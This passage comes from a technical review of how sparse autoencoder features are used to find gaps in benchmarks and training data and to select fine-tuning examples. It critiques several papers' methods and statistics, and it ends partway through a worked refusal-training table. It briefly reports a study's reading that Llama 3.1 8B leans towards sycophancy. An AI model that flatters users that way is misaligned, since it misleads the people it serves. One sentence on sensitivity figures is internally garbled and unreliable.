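Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks i and j, and M is MMLU. If all three correlations are 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, so the correction removes about half of the apparent similarity. After this correction, the correlation between shared features and similar scores rose from 68.4% to 75.5%. This supports using footprints to judge similarity, although the 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks and are therefore much weaker evidence than 28 independent pairs would be.

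The Qwen Team proposes adding benchmarks that overlap little with the current set, because they probably test something new. This could be an ability, but it could also be a different question format, since footprints include features for style and layout.

### Concepts that benchmarks miss and models handle badly

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for both test gaps and performance gaps. Their method, called Competency Gaps, averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in a question. Write s(c, i) for this average for feature c on question i. The coverage of a feature in a benchmark is

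coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / A

where A is the average of that same sum over all features in the dictionary. A feature with a coverage of 1 is as active as the average feature, and one with a coverage of 5 is five times as active. Bohacek and colleagues average the result over a set of benchmarks. They call a feature missing if its coverage is almost zero, and under-represented if it is in the lowest tenth of the rest.

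Some features will always fall in the lowest tenth, however good the benchmarks are, so "under-represented" only describes a feature's rank. The formula also compares raw activations between features. If one feature typically has smaller activations than another, it will look less covered even when both fire on the same number of questions.

Bohacek and colleagues measured how well ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias covered the features of Llama 3.1 8B. A few features dominated, including ones for the start of a conversation and for English Premier League football. Features for keeping professional boundaries in role-play and for discussing the user's own messages were among the least covered. All ten benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1%, including ones for legal compliance and for explaining why the assistant needs more information. For Gemma 2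 2B, the missing features included ones for programming syntax, academic citations and expressions of uncertainty.

Some of these gaps follow from the choice of benchmarks. None of the ten tests refusals, so features for boundaries unsurprisingly rank low. To find gaps that matter for a particular benchmark, Bohacek and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of the features it lacked and asked which were within the benchmark's scope. For example, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked a feature for assessing evidence objectively.

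They also checked a few gaps against the questions themselves. Using features from Qwen3-4B, they found almost no joint coverage of "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" in MMLU. A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. A count of single features could miss this gap, because other questions may activate each of the two features separately.

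To find performance gaps, Bohacek and colleagues weight the model's score on each question by the feature's activation:

performance(c) = Σᵢ m(i) s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

Here m(i) is the score on question i, between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature has average activations of 3, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. The model's performance on that feature is 1/4, because the first question has three times the weight of the second, and the third has no weight.

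Llama 3.1 8B scored best on features for coding and for commitment to helping the user. It scored worst on features for politely rejecting requests and maintaining boundaries, and on some features for dates, cooking times, palindromes and addition. Bohacek and colleagues interpret the high scores on helpfulness features and low scores on refusal features as a bias towards sycophancy. Gemma 2 2B's performance gaps included dates and legal terms related to fraud.

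However, the score measures how well the model answers the questions that activate a feature, which may have little to do with the ability in the feature's label. If a feature for rejecting requests is active on a maths problem, a wrong answer lowers that feature's score but is not evidence of how the model refuses requests. The score could even be low because the benchmark marked the model's refusals of harmless questions as wrong. Bohacek and colleagues warn that activation does not show capability, and that a low score may only mean the feature is active on the hardest questions.

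Rare features are also more likely to get extreme scores. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, a feature that is equally active on just two questions has a one in four chance of scoring zero. A gap in the benchmarks can therefore look like a gap in the model's performance. For three of the five models they studied, Bohacek and colleagues limited their examples to features with at least 50 supporting questions across at least five benchmarks, which reduces this problem.

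They compared their method with several others, including garak, a toolkit that probes models for vulnerabilities, and AutoDetect, in which language models write questions, adapt them to the tested model's mistakes and grade its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the categories in each system to SAE features. The table shows how many categories each method flagged as gaps.

| Model | Compared with | Categories | Flagged by the other method | Flagged by both | Flagged by Competency Gaps |
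|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | garak | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | garak | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

Bohacek and colleagues emphasise that their method recovered 98% to 100% of the gaps that AutoDetect found. But it flagged nearly every category, and flagging every category without examining the model would have done just as well. Outside garak's categories, it also flagged more than 8,000 features for Llama and more than 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 in Gemma's dictionary. The comparison does not show whether these extra gaps are real weaknesses that the other methods missed or false alarms.

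Bohacek and colleagues directly tested one gap in Qwen3-4B, which had scored badly on a feature for foreign languages and names. They wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. This is better evidence of a gap than a low score, because only the names changed. But the experiment used only one problem and 20 runs, and it didn't include a version with common English names, so it can't show whether foreign names or names in general caused the errors.

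### Why finding a gap does not show that filling it would help

The four studies measure different things, and only some of their measurements concern training data.

| Study | Data gap | Test gap | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, relative to another dataset | Only if the texts compared are benchmarks | No, though they tested one learned phrase in Tulu 3 |
| Movva and colleagues | Yes, as properties that do not differ within pairs | No | No, though they tested reward models after changing labels |
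| *Qwen-Scope* (benchmark study) | No | Yes | No |
| Bohacek and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but mixed with question difficulty |

A developer who finds a gap in a test can fill it by writing new questions. These measure the model better but don't change it. To improve the model, the developer needs to know that a performance gap exists and that the training data cause it.

Suppose a model answers only 60% of questions about dates correctly, and few of its training examples involve dates. The model may need more examples, or the few it has may contain wrong answers. Date questions may also be harder than others because they need several steps of arithmetic, or the model may be too small to do the calculations reliably. These explanations all fit the same feature counts and scores, but they call for different remedies. Adding examples would help most if the model lacked them. If the existing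 answers were wrong, correcting them might help more, as it did for LMArena's labels.

Comparing existing models doesn't settle the matter either, because models trained on more data about dates have often had more training of every kind. The Qwen Team found the same confounding in benchmark scores.

To test whether filling a gap in the training data improves the model, a developer can train one copy with 500 added examples that activate the missing features, such as examples about dates. For a fair comparison, the developer also trains a second copy with 500 extra examples of similar length and quality that do not activate those features, because 500 examples of almost anything might have helped. Both copies then need a test chosen without using those features, since otherwise a mistake in the SAE could affect the training data and the test in the same way.

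## Tests of whether sparse features measure coverage reliably

A feature's absence from the training data points to a missing behaviour only if the SAE's dictionary contains a feature for that behaviour and the feature fires on nearly all texts that show it. The feature must also respond to the behaviour itself, not to a word that often accompanies it. Another SAE trained on the same model should lead to the same conclusion, since otherwise the gap may come from the SAE and not from the data.

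If these conditions fail, a developer can make two kinds of error. A false gap is a missing feature whose behaviour is already in the data, and it leads the developer to add unnecessary examples. A hidden gap is a behaviour that is missing from the data but doesn't show up in the coverage score. Hidden gaps are worse because the developer has no reason to look for them.

### Features that do not fire on matching texts

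A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but not the similar texts that fail to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The prompt left out the feature's label, so a bad label could not lower the score. A feature that fires on seven of the ten new texts has a sensitivity of 0.7.

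Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, by checking whether its features fired on new texts that imitated passages known to activate them. Most features scored well. But among 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with real passages that activate it, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the real passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real passages judged in the same way. The failures therefore came mostly from the features and not from poor imitations.

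The effect of missed activations on measured coverage depends on how many examples of the behaviour the data contain, because a feature counts as missing only if it fails to fire on all of them. If the failures are independent, a feature with sensitivity s misses all n examples with probability (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a false gap with 1 example | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
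| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 51% | 11% |

Low sensitivity therefore causes false gaps mainly for behaviours with only a few examples, and a developer might want more examples of those anyway.

However, the failures are not always independent. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "maths" does not fire when a more specific one such as "algebra" does, because the SAE can then describe the text with fewer active features. A dataset with a thousand algebra problems might never activate the maths feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which reviews 138 studies, cites absorption as one reason not to treat an inactive feature as proof of missing information. A developer can guard against this by checking whether closely related features fire before declaring a gap. Tian and colleagues suggest studying groups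 of features that may together represent a concept more reliably than any one of them.

The problem was worse in larger dictionaries, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was higher in SAEs that allow more active features per token. The tested SAEs averaged between 20 and 200 active features. The SAE that Li and colleagues used to measure coverage allows 20, so it may be more prone to false gaps than the Qwen Team's SAEs, which allow 50 or 100.

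These averages leave out the rarest features. Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened passages. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Since coverage studies look for rare behaviours, the features they depend on may be less sensitive than those tested. A developer with an anchor set could check this by taking the passages that activate a missing feature, generating ten similar ones and counting how many activate it.

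### Concepts with no feature

A sensitivity test can only check features that are in the dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the concept appears in neither the list of relevant features nor the list of missing ones, so measured coverage can reach 100% on data with no examples of that concept.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) explain why this happens particularly to rare concepts. SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens hardly affects the average. They describe an SAE by Templeton and colleagues that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton and colleagues observed that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The dictionaries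 in the coverage studies have at most about 128,000 features.

Muhamed and colleagues propose a specialised dictionary instead of a larger one. They start with a general SAE and a small seed set of texts from the domain of interest. A retrieval system finds similar texts in a pretraining corpus, and they continue training the SAE on those. For physics, they expanded a seed of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens of web text. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, especially when they tested the SAE on physics texts in a different format. The specialised SAE had features for a larger share of rare physics words than an SAE trained further on the whole corpus did.

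They also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. For a batch of N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

L̃ = (1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is roughly the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose nine common examples each have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4, but with t = 10 the tilted loss is about 4.8, so improving the SAE's reconstruction of the rare example lowers it the most.

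In a small test model, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare words and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, it also produced features that fire on a broader range of texts. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, meaning that the SAE detects more rare concepts but separates them less finely. Broader features can make gaps in coverage harder to detect. For example, a single feature for academic dishonesty might fire on requests about plagiarism and hide the absence of requests about cheating in exams.

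To test whether specialised SAEs are useful, Muhamed and colleagues used them to remove gender bias from a classifier. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to use gender to guess a person's profession. They switched off the features responsible and measured accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialised using only five example biographies. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%. The specialised SAEs gave better control over the features, but the simple step of retraining removed most of their advantage.

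This remedy helps a developer who knows the domain but not everything in it, such as someone who has a few toxic requests and wants features for other kinds of toxic request. It doesn't help with a domain that nobody thought to include in the seed. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts, much as an unrepresentative anchor set hides gaps.

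### Different SAEs, different gaps

Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features each, SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, the type used in the coverage studies, depended more on the starting weights than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty.

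Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They paired each SAE's features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A pair counted as a strict match if the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means identical directions. The table shows the share of features with a strict match for Gemma 2 2B.

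| Training tokens | TopK-type SAE | SAE with a sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE's features are reproducible. Moderately aligned pairs of features could also be misleading. In one such pair, the first feature responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while the second responded to mathematical expressions and code.

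Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise, offer the best reply to these results. They found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and cluster in small regions of the activation space that are themselves reproducible. On this view, two SAEs often capture the same information but divide it into features differently. This is reassuring for anyone who uses an SAE as a whole, but less so for measuring coverage, because a coverage score counts individual features and so depends on how the information is divided.

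Dictionary size also changes how concepts are divided into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, three for the colours red, green and blue and three for circles, squares and triangles. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs only one active feature instead of two. Suppose a dataset contains a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle. It activates all six features in the small dictionary (100% coverage), but only three of the nine in the larger one (33%).

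Leask and colleagues found evidence of such combinations in real SAEs. They trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some duplicated what the smaller SAE already captured, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. A small dictionary can therefore miss gaps, while a large one can show a gap for every combination missing from a dataset, whether or not training on it would help the model.

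The number of features an SAE may activate at once, k, can also affect how many true features it recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reviews an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20, but only 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody can run the same check on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

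Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Li and colleagues tested how robust their method is to dictionary size and to errors in the relevance labels. A developer could also train a second SAE from different starting weights and give priority to gaps that appear in both. That would remove gaps that come from how one SAE happens to divide concepts into features, but it would not reveal a concept that both SAEs lack.

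### Features that respond to surface cues

Even a sensitive and reproducible feature may respond to something other than the behaviour in its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that supposedly detect reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts with step-by-step reasoning to texts without it. These texts also differ in style, because written-out reasoning uses many words like "wait", "but" and "let".

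For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They used max pooling, as the coverage studies do. Then they inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activate each feature into texts without reasoning. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

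A language model looked for counterexamples to the remaining features. It wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature stopped firing. No feature passed all the tests. The standard was strict, since a feature had to fire on reasoning in any wording and ignore reasoning-like phrases elsewhere.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why sparse features might favour such cues. Suppose the activation for a reasoning text has two parts, each with a length of 1. One is a fixed direction for a recurring word such as "wait". The other varies with how the reasoning is expressed and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the dictionary contains all of these directions, a sparsity penalty with λ = 0.6 subtracts 0.3 from the size of every entry and sets any entry smaller than that to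 zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.7, while the squared length of the other part falls, on average, by more than 99%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. They use the model to motivate their experiments and do not present it as a description of how SAEs learn in practice.

Cues can make a dataset's coverage look higher or lower than it is. A dataset that often uses the word "wait" could seem to cover self-correction without containing any, and max pooling makes this error more likely because one token is enough. A dataset could also seem to lack self-correction when it contains examples in unusual wording.

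The problem is probably less serious for topics than for abstract behaviours. Texts about cheating in exams nearly always use words about exams, so a feature that depends on those words will still usually detect them. But a teacher's question about how to stop students from cheating may activate the same feature, and answering it gives a model no practice at refusing. Ma and colleagues studied only features for reasoning, so it is still unknown how often features for harmful requests produce such errors.

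Better labels would partly address this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* rates a feature's description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature. Support is stronger if the description also predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and stronger still if it survives counterexamples and near misses. Li and colleagues label features from the spans that activate them most strongly, so their labels fall at the weaker end of this scale. Testing a few hundred missing features against near misses, such as the teacher's question, would take much less work than testing the whole dictionary.

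### Comparisons with simpler tools

A coverage score depends on recognising whether a text contains a concept. A common alternative to SAEs for this task is a probe, a direction in the model's activations that researchers find from labelled examples. Two studies compared SAEs with such probes, although neither measured the coverage of a training set.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Some classifiers were trained directly on a model's activations and others on up to 128 selected SAE features. For each task, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on validation data, once with the SAE-based classifiers among the candidates and once without them.

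With plenty of balanced data, an SAE-based classifier won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE-based classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when examples were scarce or one class was rare, since a classifier should need less training if a feature already represents the concept. They found no meaningful improvement in either case. The SAE-based classifiers also did worse than ordinary ones when the training labels contained errors, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

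Most of these tests used only the last token of each text, but coverage studies pool over all tokens. According to the survey, pooled SAE features have looked better in some comparisons, but much of this advantage disappears when the competing probes can also combine information across tokens.

The test in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what coverage studies do. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts at a time from the labels of SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept. They then checked whether the highest token score in each text separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.

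One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, was among the best. It averages the activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result w as a probe:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), score = h · w

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are activations from the two groups, and h is the activation at the token being scored. Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs "are not competitive" at detecting concepts. Since the test texts came from the features' labels, some of the SAEs' errors may come from bad labels rather than bad features. The distinction matters little to a developer who plans to generate training examples from the same kind of label.

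A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so somebody must first think of the concept, whereas an SAE can suggest one that nobody had considered. These results therefore do not show that developers should replace SAEs with probes. The survey similarly recommends starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and argues more strongly for SAEs when a reusable set of detailed features helps with discovery or with many different questions.

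A developer could use an SAE to propose gaps and a probe to check each one. For every missing feature, a language model would write examples of the behaviour, and the developer would train a probe on them and run it over the existing data. If the probe found many convincing matches, the gap would be false. In AxBench, 144 examples were enough to train a probe, and at the price Wu and colleagues report, generating that many would cost less than a cent. This check would remove false gaps, but it could not find gaps that the SAE missed.

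### An earlier measure of coverage in neural networks

Researchers have already tried testing neural networks by counting active internal units, a measure called neuron coverage. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, a common measure in software testing of the share of a program's statements that run during tests. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage, argues that it is much more informative than counting lines of code. A network runs largely the same code on every input, so counting lines shows little about which behaviours a test has exercised.

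Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T a set of test inputs, and f(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. Neuron coverage is

|{n in N : f(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where t is a threshold. Replacing the neurons with relevant SAE features and the test inputs with training examples gives the target-list version of feature coverage. In *DeepXplore*, even the full test set of MNIST, a collection of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

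*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how later researchers refined the measure. One version divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. This captures differences in activation strength that a single threshold ignores. Another counts a neuron as covered if it ranks among the k most active in its layer for at least one test input. A TopK SAE uses nearly the same rule to decide which features fire.

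A good coverage measure should track something developers care about, such as robustness. A robust network resists small input changes designed to cause mistakes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that neuron coverage tracks robustness poorly. Feature coverage can also rise without any improvement in the property the developer wants.

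Evidence against neuron coverage as a guide to testing doesn't show that feature coverage is a poor guide to training, for two reasons. One neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so covering it is less informative than covering a relevant SAE feature. Neuron coverage also assesses the inputs used to test a finished network, whereas feature coverage assesses data that will change the model.

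If a training experiment shows that examples chosen for missing features help more than a fair control, the method is useful even though some of the gaps were false and some of the labels wrong. That result would not rule out hidden gaps, because nobody would have written examples for a behaviour that has no feature. To find these gaps, a developer needs evidence from outside the SAE, such as user reports of the model's mistakes.

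## Experiments that choose training examples by their features

A developer with more examples than the training budget allows has to choose a subset. The developer can use SAE features to pick examples that add something new or that strongly activate a feature known to help with the task. To test either method, researchers compare a model trained on the resulting subset with models trained on subsets of the same size chosen in other ways.

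### Adding examples with new features

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) selected instruction data, which pairs requests with responses, from two public pools, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and a WizardLM dataset (70,000). They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on selections of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples. They took the features from another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a TopK SAE with 131,072 features that keeps only the 128 most active for each token. They counted a feature as firing only if its activation exceeded 10.

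Their first method, SAE-GreedSelect, works as follows:

1. Sort the pool by instruction length, longest first.
2. Start with an empty list of covered features.
3. Take the next example. If it activates at least one feature that is not on the list, select it and add its features to the list.
4. If the pool runs out before the subset is full, empty the list and go through the remaining examples again.

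The test in step 3 can never succeed as printed, because it requires the overlap between the example's features and the list to be larger than the list itself. Yang and colleagues presumably meant the union. The second method, SAE-SimScale, is for larger subsets and replaces this test with a similarity threshold of 0.8. As printed, it accepts an example that activates more than 80% of the features already on the list. This would favour repetition over diversity, so the intended rule is unclear.

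Neither method filters features by relevance. A new feature for the word "According" counts as much as a new feature for cheating in exams.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed under the looser of IFEval's two scoring methods. #InsTag adds examples with new topic tags, and Repr Filter adds examples whose dense embeddings differ enough from those of examples already chosen.

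| Selection method | Alpaca 1,000 | Alpaca 3,000 | Alpaca 5,000 | WizardLM 1,000 | WizardLM 3,000 | WizardLM 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-GreedSelect | 44.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| SAE-SimScale | 37.4 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Longest responses | 34.5 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| #InsTag | 30.3 | 35.3 | – | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
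| Repr Filter | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |

Training on all the data gave scores of 48.7 for Alpaca and 52.0 for WizardLM, so no subset did better than its full pool. Scores did not always rise with subset size, perhaps because the models trained for 15 passes over the smaller subsets but 5 over the largest.

### How much of the gain comes from length?

Longer texts in Alpaca activate more features, with a correlation of 0.92 between length and the number of features. Yang and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that fine-tuning on just the 1,000 longest responses works surprisingly well. They argue that longer responses contain more to learn.

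The correlation does not establish that, because a longer text has more chances to activate any feature, even if the model learns nothing from the extra text. A correlation of 0.92 means length accounts for about 84% of the variation in feature counts, so a method that favors new features will tend to favor longer texts too.

SAE-GreedSelect favours length in two ways: it considers the longest instructions first, and longer texts are more likely to contribute a new feature. Early on, when the list is short, almost any example will pass. The method should therefore be compared with a baseline that selects the longest instructions, which uses the same ordering without any features.

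SAE-GreedSelect's results against that baseline are mixed. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, selecting by length alone scored almost as well (43.3 against 43.7), and with 5,000 it scored three points higher. With 3,000 WizardLM examples, SAE-GreedSelect led by almost six points. Its largest lead, at 1,000 Alpaca examples, is doubtful because the paper gives the score as 44.9 in one table and 37.5 in another.

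Averaged over the six columns, SAE-GreedSelect beats selecting the longest responses by 4.9 points and selecting the longest instructions by 2.4. If 37.5 is the correct score, the leads are 3.7 and 1.2. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score has a sampling error of about two points. Yang and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so an average lead of one or two points is weak evidence that the features helped.

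The paper's text calls SAE-SimScale the best method overall, but the score it cites, 51.0, belongs to SAE-GreedSelect. The experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B give stronger support for SAE-SimScale. It matched or beat training on the longest instructions in all six comparisons on the same measure, while SAE-GreedSelect did worse than that baseline in three.

SAE-GreedSelect had its most favourable result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two responses is better and a corrected win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses. With 5,000 training examples selected from WizardLM, SAE-GreedSelect had a corrected win rate of 22.8%, compared with 9.6% for Repr Filter, 7.0% for choosing the longest responses and 6.1% for #InsTag. The same four selections differed by only about three points on IFEval. The AlpacaEval comparison also did not include a model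 trained on the longest instructions, so it does not rule out instruction length as the explanation.

Yang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training a second model on a length-matched control set, in which each selected example is replaced by a random one whose instruction and response are about as long. They also did not include a plain random subset, so the experiment does not show how much any of these methods improves on random selection.

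### Choosing examples that activate a useful feature

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS), looks for a feature that improves performance on a task when amplified, then selects the examples that activate it most:

1. Run the model on a small set of task examples. Keep the features that are active on at least 80% of them at a fixed position, just before the answer begins.
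2. Amplify each of these features in turn and measure the change in the model's task score.
3. Keep the feature with the largest improvement.
4. Score every example in the pool by that feature's activation at the same position, and select the top half.

To amplify feature f, they add a second copy of its contribution to the model's activations:

h′ = h + a_f d_f

Amplifying a feature adds a_f d_f to the original activation vector h, where a_f is the feature's activation and d_f is its direction in the SAE's decoder. This doubles the feature's activation, so if it is 3, the model continues as if it were 6. Δ(f) is the average change in the task score. Measuring this change matters because a feature that is always active on maths questions may only mark their layout. Amplifying the best maths feature raised accuracy by 12 points in Gemma-2-2B, but by only 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8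 points in Qwen3-8B.

Shi and colleagues found the features in the instruction-tuned versions of these models, then fine-tuned the base versions for one pass over the selected data. The pools contained 93,700 maths problems, 12,500 dialogues with summaries and 10,000 English–Chinese translations. They compared IGDS with random selection and three other methods. One selects the examples the model already predicts best, another scores how hard an instruction is to follow, and the third, ZIP, selects for variety.

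The maths score is the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts. The translation score comes from COMET, an automated measure of quality.

| Task and model | Full pool | Random half | Best of the three other methods | IGDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma-2-2B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
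| Translation, Gemma-2-2B | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| Translation, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Translation, Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.1 |

The headline gain of 17.4% over the full pool is the 5.6-point difference in the first row divided by the full pool's score of 32.2. Most of the other gains over the full pool are below one point. IGDS also beat random selection in all six rows and in all three summarisation tests, where the differences were smaller. That consistency is better evidence than any single score, since Shi and colleagues report only one run of each.

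Random selection was a strong baseline. On maths with Llama-3.1-8B, it beat all three of the other methods compared with IGDS. Shi and colleagues also cite research finding that many selection methods barely improve on random selection when the pool is large.

IGDS worked best with a single feature. On maths with Gemma-2-2B, scoring examples by the top three features gave 37.2 and by the top five gave 31.8, slightly below the full pool. Using every feature that passed step 1, without the amplification test, gave 33.0. Shi and colleagues got worse results as they added features, whereas Yang and colleagues try to include as many of 131,072 features as possible. The two findings are compatible because a general assistant has to follow many kinds of instruction, while a maths test measures one group of related skills.

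IGDS reads the feature's activation before the answer begins. A language model processes text from left to right, so this activation cannot depend on the answer. If two examples have the same question but only one has a correct solution, they get the same score. IGDS therefore selects questions and does not check the responses that the model will learn to reproduce.

This also means that a long response cannot directly raise an example's score, as it can in the method of Yang and colleagues. High-scoring questions could still tend to be easier or have longer solutions. Shi and colleagues do not compare the difficulty or solution length of the selected and rejected examples.

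It is also unclear what the maths feature represents. Amplifying it made the model use words like "answer" and "final" more often, so the feature may relate more to producing a final answer than to reasoning. Selecting examples for it could still help a base model that scores only 11.2 on the benchmark before fine-tuning, because some of its failures may come from not finishing with a clear answer.

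Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for Qwen3-8B to their SAEs covering only 7 of the model's 36 layers. The gains may also be smaller because Qwen3-8B had less to gain from any of this data. Fine-tuning on the full pool raised its maths score by 5 points, compared with 21 for Gemma-2-2B.

Other methods use more than one feature but still aim at a particular task. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) picks the training examples whose overall pattern of SAE activations most resembles that of examples from the target task. *FineScope* (2025) uses an SAE to extract data for one domain from a larger collection, then uses that data to restore a model's abilities after some of its weights have been pruned. The pruning makes it harder to isolate the effect of the selection, although *FineScope* also reports gains for unpruned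 models. For models that process both images and text, *SAE-V* (2025) reports that training on half the data gave more than 110% of the performance of training on the full dataset.

### A selection worked by hand

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and can train it on only two of the four examples below. The numbers are pooled feature activations. The first feature activates on harmful requests in general, and amplifying it makes the model refuse more reliably.

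| Example | Harmful request | Theft | Weapons | Drugs | Cheating in exams | Stalking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
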